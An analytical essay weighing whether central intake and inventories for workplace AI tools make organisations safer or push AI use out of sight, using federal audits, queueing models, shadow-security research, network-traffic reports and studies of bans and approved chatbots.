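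From 2021 to 2023, the Small Business Administration believed it had no AI uses to report, even though it was using machine learning to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. Officials told GAO that they had missed this use because they had looked for AI only within the office of the chief information officer. In 2024 the agency introduced a central form for reporting AI anywhere in the organisation, and its internal list for that year had 21 uses at various stages.

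This supports central intake, since the agency looked more widely and found more. But it never published the 2024 list, and officials could not tell GAO why, because nobody had documented the key decisions and the staff responsible had left. The agency first published an inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the executive order that began these requirements. A central office can evidently lose information too, and when it does, no other department is likely to have a copy.

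The SBA also used its list when it paused all its AI in March 2025 for a review by new leadership. Officials could later account for all 21 uses as paused, discontinued or never deployed. An agency without a list could have announced the same pause, but could not have told whether it had worked. The pause covered only the AI that officials knew about, and GAO did not report any search for other AI.

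Failing to publish a use of AI is different from not knowing about it. EconoTimes reports that an earlier audit found 66 uses on Homeland Security's internal inventory that the department had left out of its public reporting without formal justification. That is bad for public accountability, but the department knew about those uses. The fraud system that the SBA overlooked is a more serious failure for the argument about fragmentation.

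Listing a use doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked it, either. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required risk-management information. Some agencies may have tested their systems without recording it. The answers agencies do record can also be vague. In its entry for one facial-recognition app, Homeland Security wrote that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gave no results.

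The sorting step seems especially vulnerable. Agencies decided that 110 uses they had classed as "presumed high-impact" were not high-impact, often because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around April 2026, when high-impact uses had to meet the safeguards or stop, and that some removed the high-impact label. Some of those changes may have been correct, but agencies have a reason to remove the label if doing so lets them avoid work. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" wording could be a loophole. She said it is much easier to determine whether AI plays any part in the decision.

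These audits test inventories more than intake. An annual inventory can include tools that staff have been using for months, whereas a full intake process blocks a tool until someone has reviewed it. Supporters can fairly say that most agencies have built only half of what they propose. Sceptics can reply that even this half has stayed incomplete for years, although the law requires it. The audits also don't compare harm at agencies with good and bad inventories, so they can't show how much safer a complete inventory would make an agency.

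### Bank model inventories

Banks have long used statistical models, for example to estimate whether a borrower will repay. US supervisors issued guidance in 2011 on managing the risks of these models, in a letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other supervisors replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The supervisors now describe a model inventory as "common industry practice" and expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

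Supervisors want banks to assess their models both individually and as a group, and to look for models that depend on each other or share data and assumptions. An effective inventory contains enough information for both kinds of assessment, a purpose that the federal AI lists largely do not serve. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed.

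There is little evidence of how well banks comply. The guidance contains no figures on how many banks keep an inventory or how complete the inventories are, and supervisors generally keep their examinations of individual banks confidential. Banks face no supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, although supervisors can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices. Many banks do keep inventories, which suggests that large organisations find them worth having, but we don't know how many models the inventories miss.

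The precedent is also limited. The Federal Reserve excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and expects banks to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance would therefore not cover a bank's meeting assistant. The supervisors also don't insist on one central office. In their view, the quality of a model's validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff.

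### Limits that supporters accept

An inventory contains only what people declare or somebody finds. Organizations usually address this by comparing the list with other records, such as network traffic, expense claims and access grants. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, told the agency to keep identifying connections to outside internet platforms, as Treasury's guidance on generative AI requires. Software like Canale and Soulis's detector can find some of what the inventory is missing.

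Organisations also have to decide how much detail to record. OMB considers it impractical to report every instance of AI in commercial software, so one line such as "generating code using AI" can cover an entire department. A senior OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. One line for all of them saves a great deal of work, but if a vendor suffers a breach, an agency would need its own more detailed list to identify the product and the people using it.

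Approvals go out of date as well. The office approved the meeting assistant as it was on a particular day, and the vendor may replace the underlying model the next month. Suppose each tool has a probability $m$ of changing significantly in any month, and the office reviews each tool every $T$ months. On average, the share of approvals that are out of date is

$$1 - \frac{1 - (1-m)^T}{mT}.$$

If one tool in ten changes each month ($m$ = 0.1, an invented figure), yearly reviews leave about 40% of approvals out of date at any time, or roughly ten of the firm's 24 tools. Quarterly reviews reduce this to about 10%, or two tools, but require 96 reviews a year instead of 24. The firm's only reviewer doesn't have time for that, so the firm would have to hire someone, rely on vendors to announce their changes, or limit frequent reviews to the tools with the most access.

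A process that reviews requests one at a time can approve every tool and still miss a dangerous combination. OMB's full list of fields that an agency may have to fill in for each AI use in its inventory covers the vendor, the security authorisation and any personal information, but not the other AI tools that the system exchanges data with. A reader could therefore find two risky tools in the inventory without learning that they were connected.

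Checking every pair by hand would not be enough, because a chain can involve three or more tools, and 24 tools form 2,024 possible groups of three. It would be more practical to record whether each tool can read private data, take in text from outsiders or send data out, and which accounts it shares with other tools. Software could then search for chains that lead from an outsider's message to the firm's private data and back out. The search would still miss the connections that employees make by copying text from one tool and pasting it into another.

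## The case that intake pushes AI use out of sight

An inventory helps only with the tools people register, and registering one takes effort. A salesperson who wants a meeting assistant has to fill in a form, wait for an answer and perhaps give up the access that made the assistant attractive. Opening a chatbot on a phone requires none of this. Critics of central intake argue that people who can avoid review will do so, and that the office will end up with a list of harmless tools while riskier ones run elsewhere. This effect is called displacement, because the control moves AI use to places the organisation can't see instead of making it safer or rarer.

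The people with the most access may also be the best able to avoid the process, because someone with the rights to install software doesn't have to ask for help. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard that staff in privileged technical roles at the Australian operators also used unapproved AI.

### How a short wait becomes a long one

Suppose an intake office can complete 8 reviews a week. If it gets 7 requests a week, a request takes one week on average from submission to decision. If it gets 7.9, the average is ten weeks, although requests have risen by only 13% and the reviewers work as fast as before. With $\mu$ for the number of reviews the office can complete in a week and $\lambda$ for the number of requests that arrive, the mean time is

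$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

The wait depends on spare capacity, which has fallen from one review a week to a tenth of one.

| Requests a week | Mean time to a decision | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A quarter of a week | 1 |
| 6 | Half a week | 3 |
| 7 | 1 week | 7 |
| 7.5 | 2 weeks | 15 |
| 7.9 | 10 weeks | 79 |

Waits grow like this because work arrives unevenly. Reviewers can't use a quiet day to get ahead on requests that nobody has sent yet, and an office with almost no spare capacity takes a very long time to clear the backlog from a busy month.

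The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that review times vary a lot (following an exponential distribution), and that the office handles one request at a time in order of arrival. If every review took the same time, the ten-week wait would shrink to about five. The formula also gives a long-run average, and waits at an office that opened with no backlog would take years to get near ten weeks. The imagined firm would still have a problem, because its one reviewer can complete at most 56 reviews a year and gets 56 requests. Unless those requests arrive at perfectly even intervals, the backlog will never settle at a stable level.

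Another assumption is that nobody leaves the queue, which is what critics expect people to do. Suppose the office can review 8 requests a week, and staff want to start 10 new uses of AI a week but go around the office whenever the average wait exceeds two weeks. The office then receives 7.5 requests a week, the number that produces a two-week wait, and the other 2.5 uses go ahead without its knowledge. If staff wanted to start 20 new uses a week, the office would still receive 7.5 requests and have a two-week wait, but 12.5 uses would go around it. The office's figures would be identical in both cases, so a steady queue doesn't show that people are using the process. In the first case, raising capacity to 10.5 reviews a week would bring all 10 uses back to the office.

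### What employees do about burdensome rules

This argument needs evidence that people behave this way. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and asked why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits for themselves and, as they perceived them, for the company. They put up with inconvenience up to a point, after which they complied less. Beautement and colleagues called this limited willingness a compliance budget and said a company should manage it like any other budget.

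All the rules draw on the same budget. Kirlappos's (2016) doctoral thesis on how employees respond to security rules explains that the burdens add up and that a tight deadline reduces what people are willing to bear. It lists burdens that a time-and-motion study would miss, such as losing colleagues' trust by refusing to share a password, or looking paranoid. An intake form that takes fifteen minutes may therefore seem reasonable to the office that wrote it and still be too much for an employee who has already changed three passwords and sat through a training course that week.

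We can't determine the size of the budget from seventeen interviews, and the idea is hard to disprove because we can always explain a broken rule by saying the person's budget had run out. The idea is more useful as advice about priorities, since Beautement and colleagues recommend using the budget where compliance matters most.

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) studied what employees do after they stop following the official rules. They analysed 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each at one large multinational. The company advertised the study in its email newsletter, and the researchers offered interviews to the first 120 respondents. Participants received about $40, and the head of information security promised that nobody would identify them or follow up. The interviewers asked about a set of security policies without pressing anyone to admit breaking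 them. The researchers labelled the behaviours in the transcripts and counted how many participants described each.

All 118 participants understood that their information was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. But 53 said that security measures had blocked their work, and 38 had sometimes made their own arrangements because IT support or access to systems was slow. Thirteen described employees using a colleague's account while they waited for their own. One of them recalled a newcomer who got his access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave. Other employees changed the extension on a file to get it past the company's filter.

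Kirlappos and colleagues call these home-made arrangements "shadow security", because staff were trying to protect the company in ways that its security team couldn't see. One person in the study copied files with an unencrypted memory stick and relied on deleting them afterwards. The equivalent with AI might be an employee who removes the client's name from a contract before pasting it into a public chatbot. This gives some protection, but the remaining details may identify the client more easily than the employee realises. Line managers in the study often went along with such practices, and the three managers in the sample had received no security training.

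Secrecy also makes accidents worse. Kirlappos warns in the thesis that employees are unlikely to report a possible breach if they broke a rule in the lead-up to it. If that holds for AI, an intake rule that people ignore could delay the discovery of leaks, which intake is partly meant to speed up.

This is good evidence that friction leads to workarounds, though it comes from volunteers at a single company, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to answer the newsletter. The thesis adds a second company and brings the total to 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses. The rules covered things like passwords, memory sticks and access rights, so the studies apply to AI intake by analogy. The closest parallel is probably the employees who borrowed accounts while waiting for access. The interviews also can't show that the company would have been safer with fewer rules, because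 nobody measured the harm the rules prevented.

### Reasons to stay quiet or to shade the truth

Some people would hide their AI use even if review took five minutes. In 2026, the software company Atlassian asked 961 US office workers to judge an email by an imaginary colleague (*New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*). Everyone read the same email, but only some saw a note saying the colleague had used AI. Those who saw the note rated the colleague as much lazier and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for a prominent project.

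Even so, nearly 80% of the 1,006 people in a separate Atlassian survey said they were open with managers and colleagues about using AI. The difference in the laziness ratings also almost vanished among participants who said their workplace celebrates AI use. Atlassian concludes that culture is the remedy, but it didn't assign people to workplaces at random, so those participants may already have liked AI more.

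EMARKETER's *AI at work* reports that among workers who don't disclose their AI use, 36% like having a "secret advantage", 30% think their boss would give them more work, and 30% fear job cuts. An inventory entry that names the user and the task would reveal what these workers want to hide. Their motives support the critics' claim that an inventory will miss a lot, but are weak evidence that intake causes the secrecy, because they would exist without it.

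Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*. They interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Five of the eight whose companies prohibited generative AI said they used it secretly. Three participants described using it on a personal laptop. Another participant, fearing that details would lead to restrictions, told their employer about a use of AI but kept the description "quite generic", so a reviewer would have learned little from it.

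Eight people are a very small sample, and these professionals have unusually strong reasons to use AI. AI can describe a diagram or help search a noisy log file, tasks for which they would otherwise often need a sighted colleague's help, so under a ban they lose much more than a little convenience. A reviewer who applies a uniform rule with the average employee in mind may badly underestimate how much someone else loses when a request is refused.

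Shading a project's description matters most when the description decides how much review the project gets. In one example from the federal inventories, Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, had listed an identity tool for travellers as high-impact and completed the sections on managing its risks. In a later version, FedScoop reports, the agency relabelled the tool as presumed high-impact "but determined not", gave no justification and erased those sections. Agencies exempted 110 uses with this label, compared with 445 high-impact uses in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), or about a fifth of the combined total. These figures don't show how many of the exemptions were honest.

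Researchers can detect such behaviour more reliably in public procurement, where the thresholds are sums of money. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a reform that let public bodies preselect the bidders for contracts below certain values. Contracts then clustered just below those values, and the manipulated ones were three times as likely to go to firms that can hide their owners. Tas (2019), in *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement*, examined data from across the European Union and found that 10% to 13% of the authorities studied had probably bunched their estimates just below the thresholds.

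So a minority of public bodies probably manipulate a threshold when they benefit from it. An AI risk label may be easier to manipulate than a price, because it depends on how someone describes the project. A team could call an agent that screens job applicants a "document summariser", or split one risky system into several requests that each look harmless. Neither tactic would leave a telltale cluster of figures just below the threshold.

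### A result that follows from the definitions

Critics can also cite *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026), which uses a model built specifically for AI and reports that prohibition leaves risk close to its baseline. However, the model's formula guarantees that result. Canale and Soulis cite the finding to support their claim that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem.

The model places organisations on five levels and counts how many of seven kinds of technical control each level uses. One kind blocks websites, for example, and another stops confidential files from leaving the company. Let $T$ be the share of the seven in use. The model then calculates a gap $G$, which is roughly the share of AI risks that standard risk frameworks can't address in practice when employees use personal accounts:

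$$G = G_0\,(1 - 0.9\,T).$$

Bello and Hastings define the first level, "Prohibition", as a written ban with no technical controls. At that level $T$ is zero, so $G$ equals $G_0$, which is about 0.77. They also define the baseline gap as the gap at this level, so the ban leaves risk at the baseline by definition.

The formula doesn't include employees' behaviour, so a ban leaves a gap of 0.77 whether everybody obeys it or everybody ignores it. Adding website blocking lowers the gap to 0.67, but a company that blocked the same sites without a ban would get the same score. With all seven controls, the gap falls to 0.08. Bello and Hastings call the model directional rather than empirical, and they explain that changing their assumptions can alter the size of the improvement but never its direction.

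They also write that a ban without a usable alternative tends to turn visible experiments into concealed use. That may well be true, but they take the claim from earlier literature and don't test it with their model. Even a proper test of bans would only partly settle the argument about intake, since a review office exists to approve tools as well as refuse them.

### What critics would do instead

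Most critics want some oversight. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine warns that governance based only on restriction can drive AI use further out of view. It recommends giving staff secure, usable alternatives and making approved tools easier to use than unapproved ones. On this view, a company should buy a good assistant before it starts policing the use of others.

An approved substitute has to work for the people who need it. One participant in the study by Cha and colleagues couldn't use the chatbot their company had built because it was inaccessible. Approval also doesn't prevent careless use. Samsung had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT before the 2023 leak of its source code, as Bello and Hastings point out, so that leak was not a case of hidden use. A substitute probably helps most when the employer's contract limits what the vendor can do with the data.

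Critics would also approve low-risk uses quickly. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024) describes how the drug company AstraZeneca sorts AI systems into low, medium and high risk and sets requirements in proportion to the risk. Suppose 3 of the 7.9 weekly requests get immediate approval, and the remaining 4.9 are harder, so the office can complete only 6 a week instead of 8. By the queue formula, the average wait still falls from ten weeks to less than one.

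But a fast lane gives applicants a reason to describe their projects as low-risk. The office could discourage this by checking a random sample of fast approvals, though that would use up some of the time it has saved. It would also help to base eligibility on facts that software can verify, such as whether the tool has access to a mailbox, instead of on the applicant's description of its purpose.

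Another proposal is an amnesty, in which staff can declare, without punishment, the tools they already use. The study of shadow security offers some indirect support, because employees described their workarounds freely once the company had promised not to pursue them. But those employees were anonymous, and an inventory has to name an owner. An amnesty can also overwhelm the office. An office that can complete 8 reviews a week and already gets 7 requests a week has only one spare review, so it would need nearly two years to clear 100 declared tools. The company would have to allow most of the tools provisionally and review those with the most access first. It should also avoid repeating the offer too often, or staff will learn to wait for the next one.

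The most ambitious proposal is to move review into the business units, where people understand the work. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines a multinational with more than 50 largely independent units. The researchers, from Stanford University and the luxury-goods group LVMH, interviewed staff, collected written answers and reviewed documents. The company had a charter of AI principles, and each unit was responsible for putting it into practice.

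Some units tested their models for fairness, while others looked only at performance. Risky projects often had no single route for raising concerns, and a unit might deal with an incident without telling the rest of the company. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose three layers. The centre sets minimum standards and provides a checklist for spotting high-risk uses, a central team offers tools and advice, and the units carry out reviews and report incidents. They advise companies to "prioritize visibility over control", so that a company knows where it uses AI and who evaluates it, without prescribing every step.

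They argue that this avoids the bottleneck of a single review board, but they never observed that bottleneck because the company they studied had no such board. They did observe the weaknesses of leaving units to interpret the rules themselves. They haven't tested the three layers. The study covered only AI that the company had developed internally, so it doesn't show how local review would handle an employee's private chatbot account.

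Local review may not be quicker, either. Suppose a firm splits its review office among four business units, each with a quarter of the capacity and a quarter of the 7 weekly requests. Each unit can complete 2 reviews a week and gets 1.75 requests, so the average wait is $1/(2 - 1.75)$, or four weeks instead of one, because reviewers in a quiet unit can no longer help a busy one. To get back to one week, each unit would have to complete 2.75 reviews a week, about 38% more than before. Local reviewers might manage that if their knowledge of the work saves them enough questions, or the firm could hire more of them.

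### How much of this intake can absorb

Supporters of central intake can reply that most of these proposals are improvements to intake. A shared checklist, minimum standards and reports to the centre already amount to one process, even if people in the units make the decisions. OMB's rules for federal agencies likewise let lower-level officials accept risks. An amnesty helps fill an inventory, and offering an approved assistant requires someone to approve it.

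The reply is largely right, but accepting it means giving up the simple version of intake, in which every tool waits for the same office. It also leaves open whether a tool must be on the list before anyone uses it. Critics who want visibility before control might let the salesperson start using the meeting assistant today and register it within a month. That delay seems acceptable in return for learning that the tool exists, if the tool only drafts text from what the user types. But if it asks for full access to a mailbox, an attacker could read everything in the mailbox well before the tool is registered.

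## Whether intake reduces hidden use or moves it

Intake can make an organisation safer even if some people avoid it, as long as few enough do. How few depends on how much a review lowers the risk of using a tool and how much hiding the tool raises it. Let $r$ be the risk of a use of AI that the intake office has reviewed, $u$ the risk of one that nobody has reviewed but the organisation can see, and $h$ the risk of a hidden one. Suppose all uses start out visible and unreviewed. Once intake begins, a share $d$ of them goes into hiding and the rest go through review. The average risk falls only if

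$$(1-d)\,r + d\,h < u, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad d < \frac{u-r}{h-r}.$$

With $r$ = 4, $u$ = 10 and $h$ = 16, the limit is 50%, so intake reduces risk if it leads people to hide fewer than half of the uses. These values are invented, and the limit depends heavily on them.

| Case | Reviewed ($r$) | Visible, unreviewed ($u$) | Hidden ($h$) | Limit on the displaced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
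| Starting example | 4 | 10 | 16 | 50% |
| Careless reviews | 8 | 10 | 16 | 25% |
| Hiding adds little risk | 4 | 10 | 12 | 75% |
| Hiding adds a lot of risk | 4 | 10 | 40 | 17% |

Careless reviews halve the limit because they make the people who comply hardly any safer. That case is realistic, since most of the high-impact AI that US agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required risk-management information. Hiding a tool adds little risk if someone is using it to polish a speech, but a lot if it can read a mailbox and its vendor suffers a breach.

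The formula treats all uses as equally risky, so it overstates the benefit of intake if people are most likely to hide the riskiest uses. Suppose 20 of 100 uses carry three times the usual risk. If people hide 40% of the risky uses and 40% of the ordinary ones, total risk falls from 1,400 to 1,232. If they hide all 20 risky uses and 20 ordinary ones, the displaced share is still 40%, but total risk rises to 1,520.

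But intake can also bring hidden uses into the open. With the starting values, each hidden use that staff submit for review lowers risk by 12 units, and each visible use that they start hiding adds 6, so one disclosure offsets two newly hidden uses. Where staff already hide most of their AI use, little visible use is left to drive into hiding, so intake can do less harm than the formula suggests.

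People who obey a ban stop using AI, so their risk is zero instead of $r$. A ban therefore reduces risk if $d$ is below $u/h$, which is 62.5% here. This limit is higher than the one for intake only because the formula ignores the work that AI would have helped with.

Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned* reports a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper of 1,017 US desk workers who had used AI in the past year. 28.3% said they would keep using it if their organisation banned it, and another 14.5% said they might. The combined 43% is below that limit, but it is a share of people rather than of use. If the heaviest users are the most determined to continue, they could account for well over half of the use. People may also behave differently under a real ban.

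A manager may also know about AI use that is hidden from the company. In Cha and colleagues' study of blind and low-vision software professionals, one participant who sometimes managed other employees had "turned a blind eye" to AI use a few times. Such a manager could stop someone from doing anything reckless, but the company still couldn't find the tool after a breach.

### What network traffic shows

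Netskope sells software that inspects its customers' web traffic, so it can tell whether an employee is using a chatbot through a personal account or one the organisation manages. According to Netskope's 2026 global report, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% between October 2024 and October 2025, while the share with managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%.

The share of AI users who used personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, but the number of AI users tripled. For every 100 AI users at the start there were about 300 at the end, and 47% of 300 is 141. The number of people using personal accounts therefore rose by about 80%, from 78 to 141. Unapproved use can fairly be described as either shrinking or growing, depending on whether one measures the share of users or their number.

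Netskope's *Threat Labs Report Europe 2026* (2026) covers some of the company's European customers from March 2025 to March 2026. The share of staff using AI grew from 35% to 65%, while the share of those users with personal accounts fell by almost half. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so about 28% of staff were still using a personal account.

| Type of account | Worldwide, share of AI users | Worldwide, people per 100 original AI users | Europe, share of AI users | Europe, people per 100 staff |
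|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 78% to 47% | 78 to 141 | 79% to 43% | 28 to 28 |
| Managed | 25% to 62% | 25 to 186 | 28% to 72% | 10 to 47 |
| Both | 4% to 9% | 4 to 27 | 7% to 15% | 2 to 10 |
| Personal only | 74% to 38% | 74 to 114 | 72% to 28% | 25 to 18 |

The counts of people are rough, because they come from multiplying averages taken across many organisations. In the global report, 15% of staff use AI apps each month, compared with 65% in the European report. Geography is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The reports probably count AI use differently, so their trends are safer to compare than their levels.

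The number of people with both managed and personal accounts grew mainly because many more people had managed accounts, so the growth is only weak evidence for Netskope's view that managed tools are less convenient or capable than users want. Worldwide, the share of managed-account users who also used a personal account went from 16% at the start of the period to about 15% at the end. In Europe it fell from 25% to 21%. Still, about a fifth of personal-account users worldwide now also have a managed account, so the lack of an approved tool can't be their reason for using a personal one.

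Detected violations of data policies, such as pasting source code or customer records into a chatbot, doubled to an average of 223 a month per organisation. But users tripled and prompts rose sixfold, so detected violations fell by about a third per user and two-thirds per prompt. Netskope warns that the true increase was probably larger, because half of organisations have no enforceable data policies for AI apps. However, this gap would distort the trend only if it hid a larger share of violations in the later year, either because violations grew faster where nobody was checking or because employees moved their most sensitive work to where it wouldn't be detected.

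The data can't rule out that last possibility. A personal account on a monitored laptop is unapproved but visible, so it counts toward $u$, not $h$. A phone on a mobile network leaves no record in the traffic Netskope inspects. If a new rule leads an employee to switch from the laptop to the phone, Netskope's figures will show one fewer personal account and perhaps fewer violations, just as they would if the employee had started complying.

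Netskope also credits blocking with keeping the number of AI apps down. Nine in ten organisations block at least one AI app, and the average organisation blocks ten that staff have tried to use. The number of apps Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600, but the number the average organisation uses rose only from six to eight. Blocking may have helped, but most people have no use for hundreds of chatbots, so the number might have stayed low anyway. Organisations in the top 1%, where Netskope says controls are looser, went from 47 apps to 89. That is some evidence that blocking limits the number of apps, but these organisations may also have more reason to experiment.

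The apps that organisations block most often, ZeroGPT and DeepSeek, have close substitutes. ZeroGPT checks whether a text is AI-generated, and DeepSeek is one of many chatbots. Someone who can't open DeepSeek will probably try a permitted chatbot before using a phone to get around the block. Blocking a few apps may therefore displace little use, though blocking all of them could displace a lot.

Netskope sells the kind of controls its reports recommend. Its customers have already chosen to monitor their traffic, so they are likely to be better at moving staff to managed accounts than organisations that don't.

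### What the Australian operators described

People can describe practices that network software doesn't record. For their study of Australian infrastructure, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 people at 27 organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organisations provided water and sewerage, ten energy and seven communications. Most interviewees were executives, senior managers or heads of digital, data and AI work, and each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Three researchers analysed six interviews together to agree on themes, then analysed the rest independently and compared their interpretations. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the work.

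The researchers chose not to report how many interviewees raised each theme, partly because the sample was not meant to be representative. The study is therefore more useful for explaining how AI escapes oversight than for measuring how well any control works. It identifies three pathways, and intake would affect each differently.

The most familiar form of hidden use is "boundary bypass", in which staff put company material into a public chatbot. One operator's logs showed large numbers of documents going to ChatGPT, and another's data-protection software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Intake could easily move this use to personal phones instead of reducing it, because staff can open the same chatbot there.

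AI also enters through embedded features and unassessed uses of approved software. One interviewee gave the example of an AI analysis that reveals what a colleague earns without anyone opening a file they weren't allowed to see. Intake is unlikely to make employees hide vendor updates, because they don't introduce the updates and have little reason to conceal them. Reviewing updates takes up the office's time, but it should push much less use into hiding than reviewing employees' own choices.

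In the remaining pathway, people with technical skills or special access install tools or build their own. At one operator, staff had built systems that let a language model search internal documents, and managers found out only when the builders wanted to share them. Intake can review a tool at that point, because the tool needs support and permissions to spread. But a tool that is never shared could stay hidden, with access to whatever its builder can read.

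Approved tools reduced unapproved use but did not end it. Many operators had introduced Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that works inside Office programs, but staff kept using public chatbots, especially where they found the approved one less capable or harder to get. Habit also mattered. One interviewee said people were already using ChatGPT when the policies arrived, and that "the inertia of that has continued".

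The one operator that reported no hidden use had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. It may have acted before any habits formed. If so, early blocking would be much more effective than late blocking. Or staff may be using AI on their phones without the interviewee knowing. An interviewee elsewhere said that anyone who denies having shadow AI "is probably dreaming". One organisation isn't enough to show which explanation is right, especially since the interviewee would report no hidden use in either case.

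Interviewees at several other operators expected bans to push AI use onto personal devices. One said that the organisation then "can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations" with staff about safer ways to work. Another pointed out that people can photograph their screens. These are informed predictions, but the interviewees can't measure AI use on devices they don't monitor. Managers who have decided against blocking also have some motive to believe that it fails.

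The operators' choices reflected that belief. They generally preferred to watch, educate and offer alternatives, and some restricted public tools only after providing an approved one. The exception was DeepSeek, which every operator blocked following government advice. The incidents interviewees knew of were mostly minor, though one was a privacy breach involving personal information in code. The limited harm may be due more to how shallow the hidden use was than to how well the controls worked.

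### Separating review, blocking and approved tools

Supporters and critics of intake often argue from evidence about blocking tools or offering substitutes rather than reviewing them. Organisations tend to adopt all three measures together. If an operator buys Copilot, trains its staff and then blocks ChatGPT, any of those steps could explain a drop in unapproved use. Netskope's customers were also expanding managed accounts while they blocked apps, so their results don't isolate the effect of blocking either.

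The clearest evidence is on blocking. The US Internal Revenue Service had blocked 39 AI websites, and its logs show that staff tried to reach ChatGPT 531 times in the three months to late January 2024. Staff also got into another prohibited site nearly 200 times because nobody had created the rule to block it. These figures come from the agency's inspector general, in TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), and are described in Thomson Reuters' *IRS's AI Work Hard to Track, Watchdog Says*. They don't show whether blocked staff gave up or used their phones instead.

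In spring 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after the country's data regulator objected. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italy with a combination of other countries, weighted to approximate what would have happened without the ban. Italians' productivity recovered fairly quickly. They searched more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of "bridges" into Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. This is good evidence that blocking alone leads some people to look for a way around the block.

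We can't tell from search data how many Italians got round the 2023 block, so the case doesn't give us a displaced share to compare with the limit. An employer's block is also easier to get round, since employees need only a phone, but they may be disciplined if caught.

For approved tools, the best data come from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. Only about 6% of the workers faced a ban. Comparing people in the same occupation with similar characteristics, the researchers estimated how many had ever used a chatbot at work:

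| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

The survey didn't measure how much of this use was hidden, and Humlum and Vestergaard present the differences as descriptive. But if the differences are even partly causal, an approved chatbot creates new users as well as converting existing ones, so figures like Netskope's for growth in managed accounts will overstate how many people have given up unapproved tools.

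Total risk depends on how many people use AI as well as which tools they use. Among workers whose employer does nothing, 41 in every 100 use AI. Suppose they all use visible, unapproved tools, at 10 units of risk each, for a total of 410. If a company chatbot raises the number of users to 57 and everyone switches to it, at 4 units each, the total falls to 228. The total stays below 410 if at most 30 of the 57 keep using unapproved tools. With training and encouragement as well, 93 people use AI and the total is at least 372, so the limit drops to six people. The extra use may well be worth the risk, but in this example an organisation that promotes AI has to move nearly all users to the approved tool to keep total risk from rising.

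Providing a tool doesn't guarantee that people will use it, either. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 months of use of an approved assistant at Boston Children's Hospital. The hospital built it to handle patient information securely, and staff could get access by briefly stating on a form what they wanted it for. Of about 15,800 employees, 2,149 asked for access, and 1,134 of those (about 7% of all employees) used it at least once.

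The hospital asked people who had never used the assistant, or had soon stopped, what had put them off. About half of the 142 who replied said they hadn't had time to explore it, and 9% found it too difficult or tedious to access. Some had access to another AI platform. Rader and colleagues didn't measure use of outside tools, so the other 93% of staff could include people with no interest in AI and people pasting notes into a public chatbot. The survey also covered only people who had already filled in the form, so it missed anyone whom the form had put off.

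That omission is typical of the evidence on review. The Australian interviews include formal exceptions and risk-acceptance processes, but only as one control among many. The evidence that review drives people to hidden use comes mainly from studies of other security rules and of how people behave under bans, which are much harsher than review. A quick review that approves most requests may push very few people into hidden use.

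### A study that could settle the question

A useful study of intake needs a comparison group whose staff have access to the same new chatbots at the same time. Counting unapproved tools before and after a company introduces intake would be simpler, but it would fail because AI use is growing so fast that hidden use could rise under a good process or fall as a share of all AI use under a bad one.

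A staggered rollout could test whether intake reduces hidden use or moves it. Several large employers could introduce an approved assistant, a review process and a block on other tools a few months apart, randomly assigning each workplace one of the six possible orders. Early on, some workplaces would have only the assistant, some only review and some only the block, while others would still be waiting for their first measure. Every workplace would eventually get all three, which may make employers more willing to take part. Randomising whole sites would be better than randomising departments, because someone in a blocked department can ask a colleague in another to run a prompt.

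The study would need to last at least a year, because hidden use may take months to appear as the review queue grows and employees lose patience with it. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian ban, compared the change in developers' productivity in Italy with the change in other countries. People who got round the ban could weaken the result, so one additional check covered only the ban's first week, when productivity fell by 8.7%. A study of displacement needs a longer period because it is trying to measure how many people get round the rules.

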